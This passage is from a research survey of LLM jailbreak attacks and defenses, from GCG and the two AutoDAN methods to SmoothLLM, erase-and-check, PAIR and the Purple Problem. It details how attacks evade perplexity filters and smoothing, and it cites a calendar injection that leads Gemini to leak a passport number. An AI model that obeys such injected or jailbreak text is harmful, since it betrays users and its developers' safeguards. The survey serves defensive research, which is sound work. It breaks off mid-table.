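The weakness of text optimizers, Jain and colleagues wrote, "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not."

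### AutoDAN: writing from left to right

It changed within two months. In October 2023 Zhu and colleagues released AutoDAN, which uses gradients, as GCG does, but produces readable text.

They attributed GCG's gibberish to its swapping of tokens anywhere in a fixed-length string. Unlike changing one pixel in an image, changing an early word in a sentence can make all the later words wrong. Such a search therefore rarely produces a readable sentence, even with a penalty for high perplexity.

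AutoDAN instead writes its suffix one token at a time, from left to right, and doesn't go back to change earlier tokens. For each position it proceeds as follows:

1. Score every token in the vocabulary on two criteria: a gradient estimate of how much the token would help to produce the affirmative opening, and the probability that the model gives it as the next token. Keep the best 512.
2. Run the model on each of these candidates and compute an exact score, 100 · log p(opening | prompt with the candidate) + log p(candidate | text so far).
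3. Draw one candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely.
4. Repeat these steps until the same candidate has come out on top twice. Then add the chosen token to the text and move to the next position.

The first term of the exact score rewards tokens that help the jailbreak, and the second rewards readable ones. Which term has more influence depends on the context. Many tokens are about equally likely to follow the word "by", so the jailbreak term largely decides the choice there. When the text ends in "by inject", the readability term decides, because "ing" is almost the only sensible continuation. The attack can therefore steer the text where several continuations are plausible and keep it grammatical elsewhere.

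Zhu and colleagues tested AutoDAN against a filter that measured the perplexity of the suffix alone, so surrounding text could not dilute the score. They set the threshold at 884, which flagged 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts. They searched for universal suffixes on 25 requests and tried them on 25 others. The results for Vicuna are averages over five runs.

| Attack | Perplexity of suffix | Success without filter | Success with filter |
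|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96% | 0% |
| GCG with a perplexity penalty | 1,143 | 87% | 21% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88% | 88% |

The filter did not reduce AutoDAN's success rate. AutoDAN's prompts had lower perplexity than most ordinary user prompts, which had a median of 126, so a threshold strict enough to bring its success rate below 60% would also have flagged more than 90% of harmless prompts.

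A windowed filter could in principle catch a suffix that has low average perplexity but contains one odd phrase. AutoDAN produces few such phrases because it checks the readability of every token as it generates the suffix.

AutoDAN's suffixes also transferred to commercial models. Zhu and colleagues optimized them on Vicuna alone, then tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which screens both prompts and answers for harmful content. AutoDAN still got a harmful answer in 59% of attempts with GPT-3.5 and 29% with GPT-4, compared with 13% and 0% for GCG.

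These results probably overstate the attack's success somewhat. Zhu and colleagues counted any answer that didn't begin with a known refusal phrase as a success. When they checked answers by hand, they found that this inflated the success rate by about 10 percentage points on Vicuna and 15 on GPT-3.5. AutoDAN was also much weaker against Llama-2-Chat, which had stronger safety training. At the usual setting, a suffix developed on one request worked on only 11% of new ones. Giving the jailbreak term more weight raised this to 35%, well above GCG's 12%, but made the suffixes less readable, raising the average perplexity to 769, close to the filter's threshold.

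AutoDAN also undermined bans on known prompts, because it could produce any number of new ones that read as if a person had written them. Many used the same tricks as human-written prompts, such as setting the request in a fictional city or asking for the answer in a foreign language or as computer code. The program had no examples of these tricks to copy, but found them by searching for readable text that made the model comply.

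### The other AutoDAN

Earlier in the same month, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) published a different attack, also called AutoDAN. Both names refer to the DAN prompts, but only Liu and colleagues' attack starts from one. Human-written jailbreaks already have low perplexity (about 23 for this DAN prompt, measured with GPT-2), so the attack only had to make the prompt more effective without making it much less fluent.

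They used a genetic algorithm, a search method modeled on natural selection. A language model first rewrites the original jailbreak in many ways. The program then scores each version by how likely it makes the chatbot to begin its reply affirmatively, the same measure that GCG uses. It keeps the best prompts unchanged and creates new ones by swapping sentences between the others and having the language model reword some of the results. It also scores individual words by the average score of the prompts that contain them, and replaces words with higher-scoring near-synonyms. The search ends when the chatbot stops refusing or after a set number of rounds.

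Each of these changes tends to preserve readable sentences. The finished prompts had an average perplexity of 46 for Vicuna and 54 for Llama-2-Chat, while GCG's had 1,532 and 1,028. A filter based on the perplexity of AdvBench requests didn't stop any of them:

| Target and attack | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | 97% | 39% |
| Vicuna, genetic AutoDAN | 98% | 98% |
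| Llama-2-Chat, GCG | 45% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat, genetic AutoDAN | 61% | 61% |

Liu and colleagues found that GCG kept a success rate of 39% on Vicuna, even though Jain and colleagues had caught every GCG prompt for that model. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, while Jain and colleagues used Vicuna itself.

The genetic search doesn't use gradients, but it needs a good human-written jailbreak to start from, and its prompts are likely to resemble that original. It also performed poorly when Llama-2-Chat had a strong system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). Zhu and colleagues' program needs gradients but doesn't need an existing jailbreak.

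### Hiding gibberish through repetition

The attacker could also keep the gibberish and lower the average. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, did this by repeating the request.

Liao and Sun found that GCG, which keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss, discards many other suffixes that work. They collected these and trained a language model on them to write suffixes for any request. The model could write 200 in four seconds. The suffixes were still gibberish, and the full prompts containing them had an average perplexity of about 4,158. A filter that measured the perplexity of the whole prompt stopped every attack on Llama-2-Chat.

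They then wrote each request four times before adding the suffix. The average perplexity fell to 69, and the attack succeeded on 80% of the requests with up to 100 suffixes per request, and on 98% with up to 400. The genetic AutoDAN, with one prompt per request, succeeded on 42% in the same test.

Repetition lowers perplexity efficiently because, once a sentence is in its context, a language model can predict a second copy almost perfectly. In the earlier example, 400 tokens of ordinary prose lowered the perplexity of the request and suffix from 245 to about 10. If each repeated token carried only 0.1 nats, three more copies of the request, totaling 60 tokens, would have the same effect.

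AmpleGCG's trick works only against a filter that averages perplexity over the whole prompt, the only kind Liao and Sun tested. A windowed filter, which Jain and colleagues had described the year before, could still catch the suffix because some windows would contain only gibberish. A defender could also look for repeated sentences. Fluent attacks are a broader problem because all perplexity filters assume that an attack contains gibberish.

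### A filter that counts pairs of tokens

Windowed filters remained a serious obstacle to gibberish attacks until researchers adapted the attacks more carefully. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) built a windowed filter that needs no neural network, mainly as a common standard for comparing attacks, whether they produce gibberish or fluent text.

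The filter relies on counts from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. It estimates the probability that token b follows token a as

P(b | a) = count(a followed by b) / count(a)

and adds one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't have a probability of zero. It then computes perplexity over windows of eight tokens, each of which contains seven neighboring pairs. Looking up a count takes almost no computation, and a defender can see exactly which pair of tokens made a prompt suspicious. Boreiko and colleagues chose a lenient threshold that lets 99.9% of real text through.

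The filter worked very well against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. It reduced the success of both GCG and PRS to almost nothing. PRS is a stronger attack that places the request in a human-written template and finds a suffix by trying random token swaps.

Boreiko and colleagues then adapted both attacks to discard any swap that would fail the filter and choose the most effective of the rest. Jain and colleagues had earlier added fluency to GCG's loss, so the search had to trade fluency against effectiveness. For PRS, Boreiko and colleagues also limited the search to the 100,000 most probable pairs of tokens. On Llama 2, the original PRS attack had relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the text collection, and the adapted one rarely used them.

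Averaged over ten open models, PRS succeeded on 89% of requests without the filter and 82% with it. GCG's success rate fell from 28% to 24%. Three attacks designed to produce fluent text did worse than both under the same filter, and the best of them, the genetic AutoDAN, succeeded on 19% of requests. PRS was far more effective than these attacks even though it began as gibberish and did no more than meet the filter's requirements.

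Boreiko and colleagues wrote that the low attack success rates in Jain and colleagues' tests had created "a false sense of security". Those rates were low partly because the filters were strict. They flagged between 6% and 9% of harmless prompts, while Boreiko and colleagues' filter flagged about 0.1%. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened their filter until it rejected 5% of ordinary text, PRS could hardly exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2. A strict filter therefore offers some protection against this attack, but few companies would accept that many false positives in a chatbot.

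At the same lenient setting, PRS succeeded against Llama 2 on 90% of 50 requests without a filter and on 62% with each of three filters: one based on counts, a windowed filter using Llama 2's own probabilities, and a whole-prompt filter using the same probabilities. The count-based filter increased the computation the attacker typically needed by about half, while the windowed filter based on Llama 2 increased it nearly sevenfold.

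Researchers disagree about how useful it is to make attacks require more computation. Jain and colleagues argued that a defense has value if it increases that computation greatly. Boreiko and colleagues regard this as security through obscurity, since the model remains just as vulnerable and only the search for a working prompt takes longer. Their view seems more convincing in this case, because a sevenfold increase may deter a casual attacker, but someone who can rent more hardware will get the same success rate.

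The count-based filter's text collection was also officially limited to English. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 test requests into other languages to see whether the filter would reject ordinary sentences as gibberish. It rejected 0.3% of the English originals, but 29% of the German versions, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish. It accepted every Chinese and Korean version. A company with users in many countries would need a collection better balanced across languages before using such a filter.

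Despite these results, Boreiko and colleagues thought perplexity checks could improve safety while barely affecting users, and pointed out that the chipmaker Nvidia recommends them for commercial systems. A filter with a lenient threshold stops unmodified GCG suffixes with almost no drawbacks. It also forces attackers to adapt, which some will not bother to do.

### Google's tests on Gemini

By 2025, attackers often didn't need to adapt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of a perplexity filter and other defenses on Gemini 2.0. Because the tests concerned prompt injection, the filter examined the outside material the model retrieved rather than the user's prompt.

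In the scenario, an attacker shares a calendar event with hidden instructions to copy the user's passport number into the event's description, where the attacker can read it. Gemini encounters these instructions when the user asks it to summarize the invitation. An attack counted as a success only if Gemini made the change and the filter failed to flag the event. The researchers tested the model without the additional safeguards used in Google's products.

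The researchers set the filter to flag 1% of harmless material, a rate they already considered high. The best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though they had developed it against an undefended version of Gemini. Developing a highly successful attack on that undefended version could cost less than $10.

Shi and colleagues used three attack programs, and they expected the filter to be useful only against Beam Search, which adds a suffix of random tokens. The filter failed against the other two because they write instructions in natural language, which causes no sharp rise in perplexity. These programs write fluent text whether or not a filter is present, so evading it took no special effort.

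## Paraphrasing, retokenizing and randomly altering the prompt, 2023 to 2024

A defender can also alter every prompt before it reaches the chatbot, without deciding which prompts are attacks. GCG optimizes a suffix as an exact string of tokens, so changing a few of them may break the attack. The request itself is in ordinary language and usually keeps its meaning after rewording or a few typos. In September and October 2023, researchers proposed several defenses that rely on this difference.

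Computer vision researchers had tried to remove an attacker's changes to an image by having a generative model reconstruct it. White-box attackers overcame such defenses by modifying their search programs. Jain and colleagues tested two equivalent defenses for text.

### Paraphrasing

ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt, and the chatbot under attack received only the paraphrase. The last column of the table shows how often the same harmful requests succeeded with no suffix and no paraphrase.

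| Model | GCG | GCG, paraphrased | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost the entire effect of the suffix. Attacks then succeeded about as often as harmful requests without a suffix, which for Guanaco is nearly a third of the time. Alpaca answers almost every harmful request, so removing the suffix made little difference. Paraphrased attacks on Alpaca succeeded slightly less often than plain requests because ChatGPT sometimes recognized a request as harmful and did not paraphrase it. An attacker therefore has to get past the safety training of two models.

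Paraphrasing also worsened answers to harmless prompts. Scores on AlpacaEval fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna, given that answer as its prompt, thanked the user for the information. Jain and colleagues suspected that the losses would be larger for prompts containing examples for the model to imitate. They therefore suggested paraphrasing only prompts that a detector had flagged, so that a harmless prompt flagged by mistake would get a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

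An attacker who has the paraphraser's parameters can get around it in two steps. The attacker runs GCG against the chatbot to find a working attack prompt, then runs GCG against the paraphraser to find an input whose "paraphrase" is that attack prompt. Jain and colleagues tested the second step with Llama-2-Chat as the paraphraser and found an input that made it return all ten tokens of an attack string exactly. They expected this to be much harder for an attacker who doesn't know the paraphraser or its instructions. In 2024, researchers working on a test called the Purple Problem also tuned an attack to paraphrasing.

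Attackers don't need to control the paraphraser if their attack still works after rewording. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings*, combined four common jailbreak instructions, such as a demand to forget all restrictions, and had GPT-4 rewrite the whole prompt in obscure vocabulary. When ChatGPT paraphrased these prompts, their success rate fell from 100% to 69% on Vicuna, from 84% to 40% on the smallest Llama 2 model and from 86% to 53% on ChatGPT itself. On GPT-4 it stayed at about 30%. The researchers attributed the drops mainly to the paraphrases being easier to understand. Paraphrasing undid the obscure wording, but an accurate paraphrase keeps the instruction to forget all restrictions.

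### Retokenization

Jain and colleagues also tried a milder change that keeps every letter of the prompt but splits the text into tokens differently. Many language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together, so a common word usually ends up as one token. BPE-dropout skips a random share of these merges. If "studying" is normally a single token and the tokenizer skips the last merge, the model receives "study" and "ing". The dropout rate ranges from 0, which tokenizes the text normally, to 1, which splits it into single characters.

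Retokenizing the prompt was based on the idea that a GCG suffix depends on particular combinations of tokens, while models can read ordinary words in pieces because their training text contains many misspellings and fragments. Averaged over four runs, a dropout rate of 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco.

| Model | GCG | GCG, retokenized | Request alone | Request alone, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
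| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

Retokenization disrupted GCG's suffixes less than expected. On Vicuna, the attack kept about two-thirds of its success rate, although nobody had adapted the suffixes to the defense. Retokenization also made Vicuna answer harmful requests without a suffix nearly twice as often. Jain and colleagues concluded that models had learned to refuse harmful requests in their usual tokens and refuse less reliably when the tokens are unusual. They speculated that using BPE-dropout during training could correct this.

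Answer quality fell too. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Vicuna's win rate dropped from 54% to 48% and Guanaco's from 53% to 49%. Retokenized prompts also use more of the limited amount of text a model can process.

Jain and colleagues' adaptive attack used suffixes made of single characters separated by spaces, which BPE-dropout can't break up any further. Against the defended Vicuna it succeeded only 11% of the time, no more often than the bare request. This is weak evidence for the defense, since the ordinary suffixes already worked on half of the requests.

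### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, altered characters instead of words or tokens. They found that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could reduce its success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. A single altered copy of a prompt may by chance leave the attack working, however, so their defense makes several copies and takes a vote:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly alter q% of the characters in each. The alteration can replace scattered characters, replace one continuous stretch or insert extra characters.
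2. Run the chatbot on every copy and have a separate program judge whether each answer is harmful.
3. If more than half of the answers are harmful, return one of the harmful answers. Otherwise return one of the others.

The defense alters the whole prompt because the defender doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it begins. The method is adapted from randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label.

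SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2 when it used scattered replacements and more than six copies of the prompt. Even with two copies, the rate fell from 98% to 14% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3% on Llama 2. A later version of the paper also reports near-zero success rates for AmpleGCG and a random-search attack.

Every prompt, harmless or not, requires N runs of the chatbot. The typos also make its answers worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, altering 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. At higher rates the chatbot often replied that the question consisted of unrelated words and symbols. Several judging programs count this reply as a jailbreak, so altering more characters sometimes seemed to make the defense weaker.

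### What the vote can do

Robey and colleagues also calculated how likely SmoothLLM is to stop an attack. Let α be the probability that one altered copy does not produce a harmful answer. The defense succeeds if at least half of the N copies are harmless in this sense, which has the probability

P(defended) = Σₜ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With nine copies, at least five must defuse the attack:

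| Chance that one copy defuses the attack | Chance that the vote does |
|---|---|
| 80% | 98% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

Voting makes the more likely outcome more likely still. If small changes usually break the attack, a vote across nine altered copies stops it almost every time. If they rarely break it, the vote is worse than running a single altered copy, because it discards the occasional refusal.

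To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. The GCG prompts for Llama 2 had 168 characters on average, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10% of the prompt replaces 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. The formula then gives an α of roughly 0.8 if k is eight and about 0.99 if k is five. The guarantee is therefore strong for fragile suffixes, but α is zero if k is larger than the number of characters the defense changes.

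Robey and colleagues called this a simplifying assumption, and it turned out to be inaccurate even for GCG. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how the success of GCG and PAIR prompts on Llama 2 and Vicuna depended on the number of changed characters. It declined gradually, with no sudden drop to zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, the curve they fitted is

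ASR(k) = 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

This gives about 30% with no changes and 4% with six, then levels off slightly above 1%. The proposed weaker assumption is that after k or more changes, the attack works with a probability of at most ε. For example, with k = 6 and ε = 5%, ten copies are typically enough to stop at least 95% of attacks.

This certificate is more realistic, but it is less informative about future attacks because the defender has to estimate ε from existing ones. PAIR already requires a higher k than GCG for the same ε. The estimate also wouldn't cover a new suffix that tolerates more character changes.

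Robey and colleagues also tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive attack. GCG can't attack SmoothLLM directly, because random edits and a vote provide no gradient to follow. They built a substitute that adds its noise to tokens and has a gradient, ran GCG against it, and tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These suffixes were no stronger than ones made for an undefended model. The result shows only that this one substitute was of little use to the attacker, because image defenses had often failed once someone found a better substitute for the missing gradient.

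### Erase-and-check

In September 2023, a month before SmoothLLM appeared, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed a defense with a guarantee that does not depend on the attack being fragile (*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, 2023). They argued that attackers would keep finding ways around defenses without guarantees, as both AutoDAN attacks did with perplexity filters.

The erase-and-check procedure uses a safety filter, a program that labels a text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two tokens, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the defense rejects the prompt. For example, if an attacker adds a 20-token suffix to a harmful request and d is at least 20, one of the versions is the request alone. The defense then rejects the prompt if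 the filter recognizes the plain request as harmful.

The certificate states this for a whole collection of harmful requests P:

detection rate on P + s ≥ filter's detection rate on P, for every suffix s of at most d tokens

This holds for every possible suffix up to that length, even if the attacker knows the defense well. To compute the guaranteed detection rate, the defender only has to run the filter on plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues built one filter by instructing Llama 2 to classify prompts, and it recognized 92% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. With a limit of 20 tokens, the full procedure let 97% of harmless prompts through. For a second filter, they trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on part of AdvBench. It recognized all 120 test requests, but these came from the same collection as its training examples, so the score may not hold for other requests.

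The filter is easy to fool without the erasures. When Kumar and colleagues ran a version of GCG against the DistilBERT filter alone, adding 12 tokens reduced its detection rate to zero.

The certificate can also cover attacks in other positions, at a much higher cost. If the attacker may insert one block of tokens anywhere, the defense has to try erasing every possible block. If the added tokens may be scattered through the prompt, it has to try every combination. For a prompt of 30 tokens, this works out as follows:

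| Form of the attack | Longest attack covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 20 tokens | 411 |
| Scattered tokens | 6 tokens | 768,212 |

With the fast DistilBERT filter, checking for one inserted block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, but checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. More checks also make the filter more likely to mistake part of a harmless prompt for a harmful request. The Llama 2 filter's accuracy on harmless prompts fell noticeably when it checked for inserted blocks, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at blocks of 12 tokens.

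They also tested faster versions that try only some of the possible erasures, without the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and still caught more than 90% of GCG attacks, in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt.

The certificate covers only attacks that add a limited number of tokens to a request the filter would otherwise recognize. It doesn't cover rewritten requests, since erasing tokens from a story doesn't turn it back into a plain question. It only partly covers PRS, which adds a suffix but also puts the request in a human-written template. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for jailbreaks and defenses, reports that PRS still succeeded on 8% to 25% of requests, depending on the chatbot, against a version of erase-and-check that had a 20-token limit and used a different safety filter, Llama Guard.

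### PAIR

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), an attack that works through the meaning of the prompt. SmoothLLM's four designers and two colleagues released it a week after SmoothLLM. PAIR uses one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes a jailbreak prompt, the target answers, and a judging program classifies the answer as harmful or not. If it isn't harmful, the attacking model receives the prompt, the answer and the classification, and writes an improved prompt.

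Chao and colleagues instructed the attacking model to use logical appeals, endorsement by an authority or role-play. They ran 30 of these conversations per request, each with up to three attempts. Role-play was the most effective, accounting for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna when they tested each approach separately. Their attack, PAIR, needs only the target's answers, so it can also be used on commercial chatbots. Out of 100 requests, it succeeded on 48 with GPT-4 and 73 with Google's Gemini, but only 4 with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2.

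Chao and colleagues then took the prompts that PAIR and GCG had produced for undefended models and tried them on models protected by SmoothLLM, which made ten copies of each prompt and altered 10% of the characters in each copy.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, no defense | 88% | 4% | 51% | 48% |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 39% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GCG, no defense | 56% | 2% | 57% | 4% |
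| GCG, SmoothLLM | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

SmoothLLM stopped nearly all of the GCG prompts but only about half of the PAIR prompts on Vicuna and GPT-4. A role-play story is still recognizable with a typo in every other word, so many altered copies produce harmful answers and win the vote. SmoothLLM still offers some protection against attacks outside the family it was built for. Robey and colleagues report that it cut PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29, compared with a factor of five in this table.

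This test used PAIR as a static attack, so the figures probably understate what an attacker could achieve. An attacker could instead run PAIR directly against a chatbot defended by SmoothLLM, with the attacking model using the chatbot's refusals to revise its prompts. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), which presents a newer defense of the same kind as SmoothLLM, tests this way.

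PAIR also reduced the attacker's share of the computation. Robey and colleagues had argued that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker, because GCG needs about 256,000 evaluations to produce one suffix, while SmoothLLM rarely needs more than 20 runs to stop it. On Vicuna, PAIR needed an average of ten queries per successful jailbreak, and SmoothLLM used ten runs on every prompt in Chao and colleagues' test. A jailbreak took PAIR about half a minute and cost less than three cents, while GCG took nearly two hours on an expensive graphics processor.

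Other fluent attacks fared similarly. *CCJA* (2025), which presents an attack that keeps its prompts coherent, reports that SmoothLLM worked well against GCG but had trouble with AutoDAN and the new attack.

Robey and colleagues had suggested replacing the typos with changes that preserve meaning. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) did this by paraphrasing, summarizing, translating or otherwise rewriting copies of the prompt, then taking a vote as before. A small trained network chooses the kind of rewriting for each prompt. In tests on three models with three attacks, this balanced safety and answer quality better than the earlier defenses. But rewriting that preserves the meaning of a harmless prompt should also tend to preserve the meaning of a role-play story, so the defense still depends on rewriting disrupting the attack more easily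 than the request.

### Tests from 2025 onward

Later attacks also weakened the original assumption about suffixes. In *NonTextual Target Attack*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped GCG's goal of making the model begin with a fixed phrase. Their attack instead searches for a 20-token suffix that makes the answer as harmful as possible, as scored by a separate model. They tested it on Llama 3 with 100 requests from AdvBench, and gave GCG only 100 steps instead of the usual 500.

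| Attack | No defense | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| PAIR | 66% | 39% | 38% |
| NonTextual Target Attack | 97% | 79% | 61% |

The new suffixes lost less of their effectiveness under SmoothLLM than PAIR's fluent prompts did. So optimized suffixes are not always as fragile as the ones GCG found in 2023.

Attackers can also prepare for paraphrasing. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) studied prompt injection against systems that search a collection of documents before answering. The attacker plants a document containing a fragment of text that makes the search tool select it for certain questions. Paraphrasing the user's question, which is meant to disrupt this match, typically reduced the share of searches that returned the planted document in the top five results by less than 10%. With minimal extra effort, the attackers optimized the fragment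 on several paraphrases at once. On all 11 datasets, it then worked at least as well against paraphrasing as the original attack had with no defense.

In most real cases, an attacker may not have to prepare. In August 2026, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy) tested SmoothLLM, erase-and-check, semantic smoothing and three other defenses on six open models that people can run on their own computers. It used 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, without adapting any of them.

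For each defense, they predicted what the results would look like if its assumption were false. For example, erasing more tokens should not help against an attack that has no separate suffix, and erase-and-check let through exactly the same share of attacks however many tokens it erased. Its certificate was still mathematically correct but did not apply to these prompts.

SmoothLLM sometimes made the attacks more successful, which Pratap and colleagues attribute to the altered characters. Jain and colleagues' experiment with retokenization suggests how that could happen. Vicuna refused harmful requests less often when their words were broken into unusual tokens, and typos also produce such tokens. The vote can add to the problem, because if 60% of the altered copies produce a harmful answer, a vote among nine returns one 73% of the time.

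Against the same type of attack, the choice of model affected safety more than the choice of defense. Someone running an open model at home, without the monitoring that companies add to commercial chatbots, would therefore gain more from choosing a model with strong safety training than from adding one of these defenses to a model with weaker training.

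## Defensive prompts and training on known attacks, 2024

Filters and paraphrasers act on the user's text, but a developer can also try to make the chatbot itself refuse more reliably. One easy way is to add text to every prompt, such as a reminder to behave responsibly. Another is to train the model further on examples of attacks, which takes more computing power. Researchers tried both in late 2023 and 2024.

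### Reminders, example refusals and RPO

In December 2023, Xie, Yi and colleagues published the self-reminder defense, which places the user's message between two instructions that each tell ChatGPT to be responsible and not to generate harmful or misleading content. It needs no training and no access to the model's parameters, and *Beyond the Prompt* still used it as a baseline in November 2026.

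*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) tested the self-reminder on GPT-3.5, where it lowered the success rate of handwritten jailbreaks from 51.3% to 35.9%. The reminder helped less against PAIR and against harmful requests that a language model had reworded to sound natural. The paper attributes the difference to the conspicuous instructions in handwritten jailbreaks, which a reminder helps the model recognize, whereas a reworded request looks much like any other question.

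The reminder has not worked better on newer kinds of model. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) tested it on three diffusion language models, which fill in gaps throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The attack gives the model a document with gaps to complete. Even with the reminder, the attack succeeded on about 70% of requests from HarmBench, a widely used test set. On requests from JailbreakBench, the reminder made the attack more successful on all three models.

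*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) describes another defensive prompt, which shows the model examples of refusals and relies on its tendency to continue a pattern. The developer collects a few harmful requests, has the model refuse them, and inserts these exchanges before every user's message as if they had come earlier in the conversation. The paper also introduced the reverse attack, in which the user supplies examples of harmful answers.

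Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), from January 2024, uses a search program to find a suffix that makes a safe answer likely even when the prompt contains an attack. The search works somewhat like GCG in reverse. The developer computes the suffix once and adds it to every prompt. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) reports that a suffix optimized on Llama 2 reduced GCG's success rate to 0% on every model tested, including OpenAI's. On Llama 2, the suffix also stopped PAIR and a set of handwritten jailbreaks. It gave some protection against all the attacks in HarmBench, many of which were not used in the optimization.

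RPO's developers also designed an adaptive attack against it, which succeeded at most 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still broke RPO in 2025, along with eleven other defenses.

### The Purple Problem

When a defense fails, it's often unclear whether the developer defined harmful answers poorly or had a good definition but no reliable way to make the model follow it. In March 2024, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan separated these two steps, which they call definition and enforcement, in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*.

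An attacker can look for unsafe outputs that the developer's definition of "unsafe" misses, or get the model to produce outputs that the definition covers. The first exploits a bad definition, and the second exploits weak enforcement. To study enforcement alone, Kim and colleagues chose a case in which the definition covers exactly the outputs that are unsafe. An output is unsafe only if it contains the word "purple" or "Purple".

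They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions containing the word, on 17 topics from fairy tales to sports. A model can answer most of them without using it. For instance, when asked what red and blue make, one trained model replied that the result was a color between the two. They tested three small open models: a version of the first Llama trained to follow instructions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. Without a defense, the models avoided the word only 11% to 15% of the time.

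The attackers had white-box access, but the test otherwise favored the defenders because Kim and colleagues ignored most losses in answer quality. They discarded only models that had obviously broken down, for example by giving the same answer to everything.

The first defense was ordinary safety training. For each question, the models were trained to prefer an answer without the word "purple" to one with it. All three then avoided the word on every test question. But GCG still found suffixes that made them say it, and with these suffixes they avoided it at most 3.5% of the time. The training did make the search harder. On the first Llama, GCG had needed a 20-token suffix and 100 steps, and after the training it needed 100 tokens and about 500 steps.

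Kim and colleagues next trained the models on the attack. They computed GCG suffixes, added one at random to half the training questions, and continued the training. Then they tested the models on ten suffixes the models had never seen, and the defense succeeded every time.

Those ten suffixes were new, but they were a static attack because GCG had computed them against the models before this last round of training. When Kim and colleagues ran GCG again on the retrained models, the defense nearly always failed. The table shows how often each retrained model avoided the forbidden word.

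| Model | Ordinary questions | Unseen suffixes, computed earlier | Suffixes optimized anew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 100% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 99.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |

Some of the new suffixes took more work. GCG needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps for the first Llama, but 100 tokens and 500 steps were enough for Vicuna, no more than before.

The attackers got Llama-2-Chat to say "purple" only by removing its chat template, the markers placed around each message to separate the user's words from the model's. Neither GCG nor handwritten prompts worked with the template in place, and someone using a chatbot through a website can't remove it.

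Training on suffixes also undid some of the protection that the earlier safety training gave against ordinary questions in French. Kim and colleagues translated the questions into French and counted how often the models avoided "violet", the French word for purple. After the ordinary safety training, all three models avoided it at least 98% of the time, although they had seen only English examples. After the training on suffixes, the rate fell to 68% for the first Llama, 73% for Llama-2-Chat and 25% for Vicuna.

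### Adaptive attacks on three prompt defenses

Kim and colleagues also combined the safety-trained models with defenses that work on the prompt. Each cell in this table gives the defense's success rate against the existing GCG suffixes, then against an adaptive attack.

| Defense | Llama | Vicuna | Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
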